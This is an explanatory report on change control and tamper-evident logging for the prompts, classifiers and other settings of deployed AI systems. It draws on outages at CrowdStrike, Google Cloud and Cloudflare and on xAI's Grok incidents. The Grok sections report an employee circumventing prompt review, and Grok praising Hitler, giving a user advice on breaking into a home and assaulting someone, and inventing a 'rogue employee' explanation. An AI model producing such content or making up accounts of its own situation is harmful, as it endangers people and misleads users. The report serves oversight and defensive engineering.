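# Change control and tamper-evident logs for the prompts and settings of deployed AI systems

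## The settings that shape a deployed AI system and how edits to them are controlled

Change control, or change management, is the procedure by which people propose, review, approve, test and release an edit to a working system and, if necessary, reverse it. Software companies have long applied it to program code, and they can also apply it to the settings of a deployed AI system such as a chatbot. A chatbot's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its serving configuration. The serving configuration is all the settings outside the weights that shape the output, including prompts, safety classifiers, sampling settings, routing and tool permissions. Engineers can edit these settings without retraining the model, and a small edit can change what many people read. In May 2025, for example, an unauthorised edit to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon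 Musk's company xAI, caused it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects.

The controls on an edit to a setting depend on where the setting is stored. A source repository holds program files and the history of changes to them. A feature-flag service is a central store of switches and values that running servers read, so a new value takes effect without a new release of the program. Over 99% of services at Meta read settings from one such store, Configerator, and thousands of employees regularly edit it, according to Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*. Other products read their settings from an ordinary database, or let a customer's staff choose them on an administrator's console, a web page of forms. Firms differ considerably in which settings they keep in each place.

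### The path of one request

A customer might write to the chatbot on a bank's website, "You charged my card twice. Can I have the second payment back?"

A router, which is a program or small model, first picks which model will answer a message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any stated wish such as "think hard about this". Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception. Engineers often keep routing rules in a feature-flag service so they can shift traffic between models as load changes. OpenAI continuously trains its router on signals such as users switching models, so the router's choices can drift without any edit to review.

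Next the program puts the system prompt in front of the customer's words. The operator uses this text to instruct the model in every conversation, for example on what the assistant is called, which questions it should hand to a human, and when it may offer a refund. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorted the words of 407 prompts from 62 vendors by function and put about 58% under tools and procedures and about 5% under safety policy, though people tend to read leaked prompts as statements of a company's values. The figures are rough, because most of the prompts had leaked and the automated sorting agreed with a check on only 35 of 48 sample passages, but the gap would remain even with a lot of error. Developers often keep the prompt in the source repository, as a text file or a string in the code. Some keep it in a database row so that staff can reword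 it without a release.

A deployed AI system may use several prompts. In a business application, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), one question often passes through a safety check, a step that classifies what the user wants, a step that rewrites the query, a step that drafts an answer from retrieved documents, and a formatting step, each with its own prompt.

The choice of model is also a setting, usually a name and version on one line in the repository or the flag service. If the bank rents the model from a provider, that line can stay the same while the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites measurements in which the share of the code GPT-4 generated that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, under the same service name.

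The model gives a score to each candidate for the next word (strictly, for the next token, which may be part of a word). The sampling settings are the numbers that govern how the program picks a word from those scores. The best known is temperature, written T, which enters the probability of word i like this, where z is a word's score and the sum runs over all candidates:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

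Suppose the bank's reply has got as far as "The refund should arrive on", and only three words are in the running.

| Next word | Score | Chance at temperature 1.0 | Chance at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | 54.7% | 92.4% |
| Tuesday | 1.5 | 33.1% | 7.6% |
| Friday | 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.05% |

Dividing the scores by 0.2 multiplies every gap between them by five. At a temperature of 1.0, about one customer in eight reads "Friday", and at 0.2 about one in two thousand does. A low temperature makes the top-scored word come out more consistently, whether it is right or wrong. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third of a small open model's 120 test outputs changed when its temperature was raised from 0, where the program always takes the top-scored word, to 0.7.

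Temperature is usually set in the code that calls the model or in the flag service, but the model may not use it. According to the documentation of OpenRouter, a reseller of access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the caller sends. A bank that moved to that model could have a reviewed and approved temperature of 0.2 in its repository that has no effect.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and blocks those above a threshold. It may run before the main model or check the answer as it is generated. Suppose ten messages score 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.32, 0.45, 0.58, 0.67, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, and a careful human reader would call only the ones at 0.67, 0.93 and 0.97 harmful. A threshold of 0.5 blocks all three harmful messages and two harmless ones, perhaps from customers asking how card fraud works so that they can avoid it. Raising the threshold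 to 0.9 lets both harmless messages through, but also the harmful one at 0.67. This edit changes a single digit, and the threshold is typically stored in a flag service so that staff can lower it quickly during an attack.

What happens after a classifier blocks a request is also a setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless cybersecurity or machine-learning work can trigger the classifiers on its Claude models, and explains how a developer can have a declined request run again on another model. In the default mode, Anthropic's servers choose that model, and the choice can change as the company revises its recommendations, but the response names the model that answered. In the Claude chatbot, switching is on by default and the user sees a notice, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic notes that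 content the user never typed can trigger a block, because for some models the checks also cover memory, web results and files. Such disclosure has not always been enough. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers of Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell which model they were getting.

To deal with the double charge, the model has to look at the customer's account. It outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "list the last ten card payments", and an ordinary program carries out the request if the tool permissions allow it. Those permissions set which tools the model may call, within what limits, and whether a human must confirm. The bank's own staff can often change them on an administrator's console. The prompt may also state limits, but the model may fail to follow an instruction such as "Do not refund more than £50", whereas a £50 cap in the refund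 program holds whatever the model outputs.

The last part is post-processing, code that alters the finished text, for example by masking card numbers, adding a legal notice or turning references into links. It is usually kept in the source repository with the rest of the program. A fault in this code changes what the customer reads even though the model and its prompt are unchanged.

### The controls on an edit

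An edit should go through version control first. Version control stores each version of a file with the author's account, the time and a short message. It identifies each version by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the content changes. Anyone with access can see which words of a prompt changed between versions. But version control records only the edits made through it. If someone edits the prompt directly in a database, the repository still holds the old text and shows no sign of the change. Version control also misses a provider's release of a new model, which, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, is not a change event inside the organisation that uses the model.

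The edit history can also lack detail. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public repositories up to August 2024. Of the 931 commits (saved sets of edits) they examined, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt in the message, and 142 of those used only general wording such as "Update prompts". A language model picked out the messages, so the exact share is uncertain. These were open-source projects, and a large chatbot company may well keep better notes.

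An approval gate enforces second-person review by blocking an edit from release until someone other than its author has recorded their consent. The record shows that two accounts agreed to this exact text, but not whether the second person read it carefully. Even a careful reader can miss problems in a prompt, because the effect of one sentence depends on all the others. In one of the repositories that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, a developer changed an instruction to write code "in chunks of 400 lines" to 150, but the prompt still ended with an order to generate the next 400 lines. A reviewer who looked only at the changed line would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers of commercial prompts have far more to read. Patsakis and colleagues counted about 1,300 words added or removed per release in the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Sonnet models, and the leaked versions of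 five Claude prompts averaged about 20,000 words, over six times the length of the published ones.

Next, the team tests the edited configuration by running it on a fixed set of inputs and comparing the outputs with what it expects. Su and colleagues found that a test suite caught tampering when it included a question about the altered behaviour and mostly missed it otherwise. Tests can also miss rare faults. If an edit spoils one conversation in a thousand and the team tests 200, the chance that every test passes is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes that Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun, only 7 had usable test cases or example inputs.

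In a staged rollout, the team releases the change to a small share of traffic and widens it only if measurements stay normal. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes a typical plan that starts with 20 servers and then moves to a full cluster of thousands. Each phase has a rule, such as that the click-through rate on the new setting must not fall more than a set percentage below the rate on the old one. This catches faults that are too rare for tests. One per cent of a million daily conversations is 10,000, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations should appear about ten times a day. A rollout can still miss faults that the team's measurements don't detect. For example, a bank chatbot that starts to agree with whatever its customers claim might leave click-through and satisfaction scores unchanged, or raise them.

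Rollback means restoring the previous version. If a problem stops after a rollback, the edit probably caused it. A rollback cannot take back answers that customers have read or refunds that a tool has paid. It requires that the old version still exist, and providers retire hosted models within twelve to eighteen months of general availability, according to *AI Assurance*. Rollback can also be too slow to contain a bad change. Configerator distributes a change to all of Meta's servers in a few seconds, and Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* warns that recovery can take longer when the change also breaks the internal tools that engineers need to find and undo it.

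The audit log records who did what to which setting, and when. A good one includes changes made through a console or database that version control misses. The log is unreliable if the people who edit the settings can also edit the log, so some organisations use an append-only log, which lets software add entries but does not allow anyone to alter or remove them. A log is tamper-evident if others can detect an alteration afterwards, for instance because a tree of hashes ties all the entries to one published fingerprint. This is a weaker guarantee than making alteration impossible. The entries also identify only accounts, so they cannot establish whether an account's owner was the person using it.

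All these records describe what people did to the stored settings, but they don't show whether the running servers loaded those settings. To help check this, a manifest lists a deployment's components with the hash of each, so that an engineer can compare the declared list with the one observed on the live system. An attestation goes further than a manifest because the hardware, or the system that built the software, signs a statement of exactly which software or settings it loaded.

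### Four kinds of change that go wrong

An insider may make a change that nobody approved. For example, a bank engineer with legitimate access to the live database could rewrite the system prompt there. An approval gate prevents this only if it cannot be bypassed. Otherwise, the bank depends on the audit log to identify the account that made the change.

A change planted by an outsider can look like an internal one. If the intruder steals an engineer's password, the log attributes the change to an innocent employee. If the intruder submits an edit in the ordinary way and a hurried reviewer accepts it, the records show a properly approved change.

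Some approved changes have harmful effects that nobody foresaw or measured, even though everyone followed the procedure. Hash checks and logs don't detect these effects, because the live setting matches the approved one and the log is complete. The bank has to rely on tests, measurements during the rollout, or customers' complaints to find the harm.

An accidental change leaves a live setting that nobody intended. Someone might type a classifier threshold of 0.09 instead of 0.9, so that the classifier rejects nine of the ten messages in the example above, or a script might restore last year's prompt. Comparing hashes works well if the approved file was correct and the wrong one went live. If the reviewer approved a file that already contained the mistake, the hashes match, and the case is closer to an approved but harmful change. Intent is the hardest part to establish from records, because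 the log entries for a mistake and for sabotage can be identical.

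## Why configuration has been easier to change than code: the CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages

CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare all release new code to a few machines or customers first. But between July 2024 and December 2025, each caused at least one large outage by changing a setting, because the change spread too fast for anyone to stop it. None of the outages involved an attack, and as far as the companies' accounts show, the engineers followed the usual procedure for such changes. Those accounts are detailed enough to show which checks the settings skipped.

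### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software for company computers. On Windows, its main component, the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error that the program cannot handle stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the sensor. New sensor code goes through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two releases behind. CrowdStrike also sends out patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. It classes these as configuration data, and it sent them out without a staged rollout. Even customers who had chosen to stay a release behind could not choose to delay the patterns.

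Detection engineers create a pattern by filling in fields on a screen. One type of pattern, which watches how Windows programs pass data to each other, had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike released that code on 28 February 2024. The mismatch caused no problems for almost five months because every pattern of this type had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

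At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns in a file called Channel File 291, and one of them had a real criterion in the 21st field. Sensors tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and hospitals and airlines were among the organisations disrupted. CrowdStrike withdrew the bad content after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet connected but did not revive those that had crashed. Ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

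Before release, a checking program called the Content Validator compared the file with the written definition of the pattern type, which gave 21 fields, and passed it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the build process never compared that definition with the code, and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The company had also been reassured by four earlier patterns of the same type that had worked, though none of them had used the faulty field. Microsoft's certification tests for the sensor ran with the pattern files that existed on the day of certification, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

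CrowdStrike then made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and its build tools now count the inputs for each pattern type. The company also tests each new pattern before releasing it to successively larger groups of customers, waiting after each group. Customers can now choose when and where to install the updates.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software to other firms, uses a program called Service Control to check each request to its services, for example whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check to it and released the change region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy, and nobody had entered one yet. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by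 one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's report on what happened next.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. Google copies these tables around the world within seconds because it manages quotas globally. In every region, Service Control tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

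Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new check had a built-in off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in the Iowa region so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. In its first summary, Google reported a three-hour outage, but some products took much longer to recover. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's running updates, lists Vertex AI Online Prediction, a service that runs AI models for customers, as recovering at 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the outage started.

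In its first summary, Google attributed the outage to an invalid automated quota update. The full report does not specify whether a person or a program wrote the blank fields, and neither account mentions any check on the policy before it went live. Google has since promised to copy such data around the world in steps, with enough time between them to notice a problem, even for settings the business wants to apply everywhere at once. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default, and to let requests through when a check like the one in this outage fails.

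### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries and screens web traffic for other companies' sites. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the features of a request that the model should consider. A program regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every server so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack. The file is part of the model's serving configuration, and a fault in it caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

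At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare engineers changed the access permissions on the database that supplies the file. A query that had returned each feature once now also returned duplicates, and the file doubled in size. The server software could hold at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The bad file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. The permission change was going out gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and at first the engineers suspected an attack. Core traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. In a later post, Cloudflare put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the original timeline.

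No one had edited the feature file, so requiring approval for edits would not have blocked it. Having the servers check each new file would have helped, and Cloudflare decided to treat files from its own systems as strictly as input from users.

Cloudflare had begun work on staged rollouts for configuration when the second outage came. On 5 December, its engineers were raising the amount of each web request that its firewall inspects from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers against a newly published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released this change gradually, and during the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Because customers did not depend on the tool, the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. The off switch triggered a bug that had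 existed in the older version of the server software for many years. Sites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors for 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The engineers had followed the standard procedure for the off switch, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before.

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. A new internal system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors server health and reverses the change if the measurements show a problem. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Teams could already release configuration gradually, but each had to set this up itself, and many had not. Gradual release now applies "in most cases", so some changes still reach the whole network at once.

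### Why the settings skipped the checks

The companies had built the fast routes on purpose. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare defend against attackers who change their methods daily, and releasing a new detection pattern slowly leaves customers exposed. Google wanted quotas to be consistent everywhere. But once a fast route exists, people also use it for changes that aren't urgent. Cloudflare could have taken a day to turn off its testing tool, but the change took seconds because the tool's switch was in the global configuration system. The urgent firewall change went out slowly because it belonged to the other system.

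Settings also skip the compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run and rejects some kinds of mistake. Cloudflare noted that a language with stricter rules about types of data would have prevented the December bug, and the same logic rewritten in such a language did not fail. Settings files usually get no such check unless a company builds one. An article in acmqueue, a magazine for software practitioners, about Facebook's practice recommends structured file formats, so that a misspelled field name or a word in place of a number causes an error before release. Companies can add their own checks for more detailed requirements, and a rule against blank fields might have caught Google's policy. CrowdStrike had a checker, but it failed because it relied on the same wrong number as the file it was checking.

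The people who edit a setting often did not write the code that reads it. CrowdStrike's detection engineers worked from a definition with 21 fields, and the mismatch was in code they had no reason to open. Cloudflare's customers can change their own settings, and those changes spread through the same fast system as the company's own. In November, people working on Cloudflare's database permissions made a change that broke the feature file.

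The usual tests check code with the data that exists when the tests run, so they can miss a fault that a later setting triggers. CrowdStrike's fault was in released software for almost five months before a setting triggered it, Google's for two weeks and Cloudflare's December fault for years. Google had followed good practice by releasing its code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout.

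Bugs in code were part of the problem, and many of the remedies are ordinary repairs to programs. Better testing would help, but a staged rollout also limits the damage from bugs nobody has found yet. The CrowdStrike pattern crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a relevant event, and the Google policy crashed every region it reached, so releasing either one to a small group first would have shown the fault. Cloudflare's November file is a slightly harder case because good and bad versions alternated, but a server that received a bad one failed immediately.

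### Facebook's Configerator

Facebook, now Meta, had taken up the problem a decade earlier. By 2015 its engineers were changing settings thousands of times a day, more often than they changed code, according to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*. The paper treats mistakes in settings as a major source of outages on the site. The company responded by putting settings through much the same steps as code, with review by a colleague, automated checks and a trial on a few servers before wider release.

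Meta has since added a last step in which a new value goes to one randomly chosen data centre region. Meta has more than 20 regions and runs its main products in many of them, so a bad value can take down a whole region without much effect on users. A smaller company with two data centres could not copy this approach.

Facebook's Configerator shows that checks need not make distribution slow. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a translated digest of the 2015 paper, gives about 14.5 seconds as the baseline delay for a change to reach the servers. The review and the trial happen before that, and the engineer has to wait for them. The same digest attributes 16% of Facebook's high-impact incidents over three months to configuration. It is hard to know whether this is a good result, since there is no figure for Facebook without Configerator. In one incident the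 automated trial rejected the change, but an engineer was able to ignore the rejection and go ahead.

The system also did not benefit every setting. An engineer at Meta said that extending one protective check to more of the company's configurations took several years.

### Prompts

Configuration changes have caused outages in AI systems too. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change overloaded the safety filtering service that Google runs for all its Gemini models. Customers using the models through Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, had more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud. Automated monitoring alerted the engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the previous configuration. Google then promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

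After the June 2025 outage, Google chose the popular remedy of letting requests through when a quota check fails. At worst, that costs the company some unpaid usage. If a safety classifier fails and the system lets everything through, users may receive the text that the classifier was there to stop. The operator therefore has to choose between an outage and unscreened answers, which is more reason to catch a faulty classifier setting before it spreads.

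A system prompt is even easier to change without checks, because almost any text is a valid prompt. Suppose the bank's prompt contains the line "This customer's refund limit is {limit}", and a programmer renames the value that should fill the gap. This is much like CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values. Some template tools would leave the gap blank, and the model would receive "This customer's refund limit is ." The program would keep running, and the chatbot might make up a limit. An automated check could easily confirm that every gap has a value, but not whether a new sentence about refunds is a good idea or contradicts another sentence three pages later.

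More people can edit a prompt, too. Changing Service Control takes a programmer, but a product manager or a lawyer can reword an instruction written in English. Operators also value the speed of prompt edits and have used them as emergency fixes because retraining a model takes far longer.

Staged rollouts work less well for prompts than for settings that crash a server when they are wrong. A crashing server produces errors that software can count. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, and in December Cloudflare declared an incident within three. A chatbot with a bad prompt, however, still answers fluently and on time. Cloudflare's November outage included a small version of this problem. The oversized file did not crash the older server software, but every request there got a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots would have turned away real visitors.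 A monitor that counted only server errors would have missed that. To catch the equivalent fault in a prompt, the operator has to evaluate the answers during the rollout, for example by having people or another model grade a sample.

If the operator keeps the prompt as a file in the source repository, an edit normally goes through the same approval and gradual release as a change to the program. If staff can change the prompt in a live database, as at McKinsey with its internal assistant Lilli, the edit can skip both steps, for the same reason that Cloudflare's switch did.

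The best evidence on how developers handle prompts comes from the first group. Tafreshipour and colleagues, who found that most commit messages did not mention the prompt, also found that developers mainly added or modified text and made most changes while working on new features. This probably explains some of the omissions, since a developer who adjusts a prompt while adding a feature will describe the feature. It also means that a reviewer often sees the new wording as a few lines in a large set of code changes.

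The study is biased in favour of prompts because the researchers could trace only those that developers had put under version control. A prompt kept in a private database or on an administrator's console leaves no public history, so the study cannot show how often such prompts change without review. On the other hand, many public repositories are small projects with one or two contributors, who have little reason to write careful notes for each other.

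In more recent work on commercial prompts, Patsakis and colleagues measured how much Anthropic's published prompts change from one release to the next. Their counts do not show who proposed a sentence, what tests it passed or whether a second person approved it, because Anthropic publishes the prompts without their edit history.

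## Unapproved and unintended prompt changes at xAI, February to July 2025

Companies rarely explain how a particular sentence got into a system prompt, but in 2025 xAI had to do so three times for its chatbot, Grok. People can use Grok in an app or by tagging it in a post on X, Musk's social network, where its replies are public. In February and May, someone edited the prompt without approval. In July, by xAI's account, an update to other code mistakenly restored old instructions.

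### February: an instruction to ignore sources

About a week after xAI released its Grok 3 model, users on X found a new line in the chatbot's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit on X. He wrote that an employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had no part in the change.

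Nothing in this account suggests that xAI's systems blocked unapproved prompt edits. If xAI had a rule that a second person must agree to an edit, the employee could ignore it. The control that worked was letting users read Grok's prompt. Babuschkin posted that users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do. By July that post was no longer on X, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models.

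Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and he took this as a sign that the system was working. The system did find the edit afterwards, but this depended on outsiders happening to look and on the line being blunt enough for anyone to see the problem. A subtler instruction, such as one to prefer some kinds of source over others, might have stayed for months. Babuschkin gave no start time, so it is unclear how long the line was live, and the public record consists of posts and screenshots.

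The reversal also left unclear whether the prompt explained Grok's answers. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other means, such as further training. A more mundane possibility is that the answers changed because Grok searches X for relevant posts, which vary from week to week. When someone asked for openness about settings other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

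### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X. Users who asked it about a streaming service's new name, baseball or video games got paragraphs about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. She told Newsday (2025) that the replies made nearly identical points, whereas chatbot answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it come up too often.

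Users and reporters noticed the strange replies first. According to The Decoder, New York Times journalist Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern. xAI gave a start time for the edit but no end time. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that the replies lasted "a few hours", and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported several hours. Newsday reported that the fixes also came on Wednesday, so the edit was live for just under 21 hours at most. xAI did not explain the incident until late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), which reported the explanation, appeared nearly 43 hours after the edit.

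In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces in full, xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. xAI also said that it had a code review process for prompt changes and that this process "was circumvented". Babuschkin had not mentioned either point in February.

xAI did not explain how. The employee might have written the new text straight into whatever store the live bot reads, or used an administrator's right to approve their own change, or taken a fast route meant for emergencies. These call for different repairs. A ban on self-approval does nothing about someone who can write to the live store, which needs either tighter access or a check for approval at the moment the servers load the prompt.

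The company made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change".
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a 24/7 monitoring team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI's statement did not include the text of the edit or say how it was made or who made it. Much of the coverage referred to a "rogue employee", a phrase that does not appear in the statement. It comes from a joking reply by Grok about "some rogue employee at xAI", after a user asked whether Grok had been put in timeout. A chatbot has no access to its maker's audit log, so the reply is not evidence of who made the edit. xAI only implied that an employee was responsible, by promising to stop employees from doing it again.

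xAI's account is consistent with what people saw. Golbeck inferred that the answer was hard-coded, which fits a prompt directing a specific response, and the replies stopped once the company intervened. Sceptics point out that the edit matched opinions Musk had posted, and that xAI was blaming an unapproved change for the second time in three months. Musk's opinions are a reason to ask who wanted the edit, but they do not show who made it. VentureBeat said it was unclear whether the edit was a political stunt, a protest by an unhappy employee or an experiment that went wrong.

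xAI could have settled much of this without naming anyone. The old and new text side by side, the time of the reversal and the route by which the edit reached the live bot would have been enough to judge whether the promised checks addressed the problem. A change log normally holds the first two.

On 15 May, after the reported fix, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the edit, since a prompt that Grok gave as its own told it to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. This is weak evidence, because a model can invent a prompt when asked for one. But the prompt that xAI published the same day, presumably the approved one, also told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The Holocaust answer may therefore have come from instructions that the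 company had approved.

### July: instructions that came back

Two changes to Grok's instructions took effect within a few days of each other in early July, and reports at the time confused them.

xAI published one of them on GitHub. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dated this edit to the weekend of 5 and 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dated it to the Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the non-profit CivAI. By Tuesday morning, reporters were quoting the new wording back to the public.

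The other change was not on GitHub. At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated upstream code, which prepares the model's input before the model runs. The update added a set of instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces xAI's full statement, which lists the instructions. Some are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

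On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave a user detailed suggestions for breaking into another user's home and assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the update. News From The States also reported that the shutdown came after 5 PM Central.

xAI described more controls this time. It tests each new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the combination, including how the bot's special prompt handles the range of personalities found on X. Technical staff then watch the live bot. The company did not specify whether the update of 7 July went through those tests. If it did, they missed behaviour that was obvious within a day. If it didn't, the likely reason is that the engineers saw it as a change to code and not to the prompt. That would fit xAI's later description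 of the update as "unintended".

The monitoring also looks slow. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the bot stayed on until mid-afternoon, at least three hours later. The round-the-clock team promised in May should have been at work when the update went live at 11 PM. Perhaps the worst replies only began in the morning, when more people were posting, but xAI published no counts that would show this.

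To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad behaviour went away. They blamed three lines: the one about offending people, the one about reflecting the post's tone, and one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces this part of the statement.

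This disclosure was much fuller than the one in May, giving outsiders the offending text, start and end times, and a proposed mechanism. But xAI wrote the account afterwards, and it quoted "follow the tone and context" as if it were an instruction, although that phrase is not in the list of instructions it gave. An export from the log would have avoided this discrepancy.

The company's explanations also shifted over the week. On Tuesday night, a post from Grok's account on X mentioned improving the model's training. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday, xAI issued its statement about the code, which it described as independent of the underlying model. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025), Musk posted on Saturday that he had spent several hours trying to solve the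 problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the problem was "a bug, plain and simple" and confined to the layer that connects Grok to X.

Musk's and Lim's accounts can both be partly right. The instructions may have set off the behaviour, while the training determined how far the model would go. Willison quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison thought that even if the prompt was the trigger, the episode pointed to looser safety work on the model. On that view, deleting the appended instructions did not fix the model's underlying weakness.

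It is also unclear whether the edit that xAI had published, the line about politically incorrect claims, contributed to the incident. xAI removed the line on Tuesday night, according to GitHub logs cited in WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, but its Friday statement did not blame it. The engineers may have removed it as a precaution while they were still looking for the cause, or because they thought it contributed. Both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July, and xAI released no ablation results that would separate their effects.

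In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, lawmakers (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025) asked whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway. A separate group of House members wrote to the Pentagon about its own contract for Grok and asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" that version. An approval gate restrains ordinary employees, but it may not restrain an owner who can order the reviewers to approve a change.

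### Why the GitHub repository did not show the July change

Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and did not find it. So the change that did the most damage was not published, despite the promise to publish every prompt change.

When a request arrives, a program usually assembles the text that the model will receive. It reads a template file, which holds the fixed instructions with gaps for things such as the date. It fills the gaps, adds the user's post and the rest of the thread, and may add further instructions depending on where the request came from. The GitHub repository holds the template files. If other code appends a paragraph after the program has read the template, the model receives that paragraph but the template file does not change. The file's hash stays the same, and a reviewer who compares versions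 from before and after the addition sees no difference.

Better security for the repository would not have helped, because even a tamper-evident, append-only log would have shown that nobody had changed the template. Stricter review of prompt edits would have caught the change only if xAI's rules counted any code that can add words to the prompt as part of the prompt.

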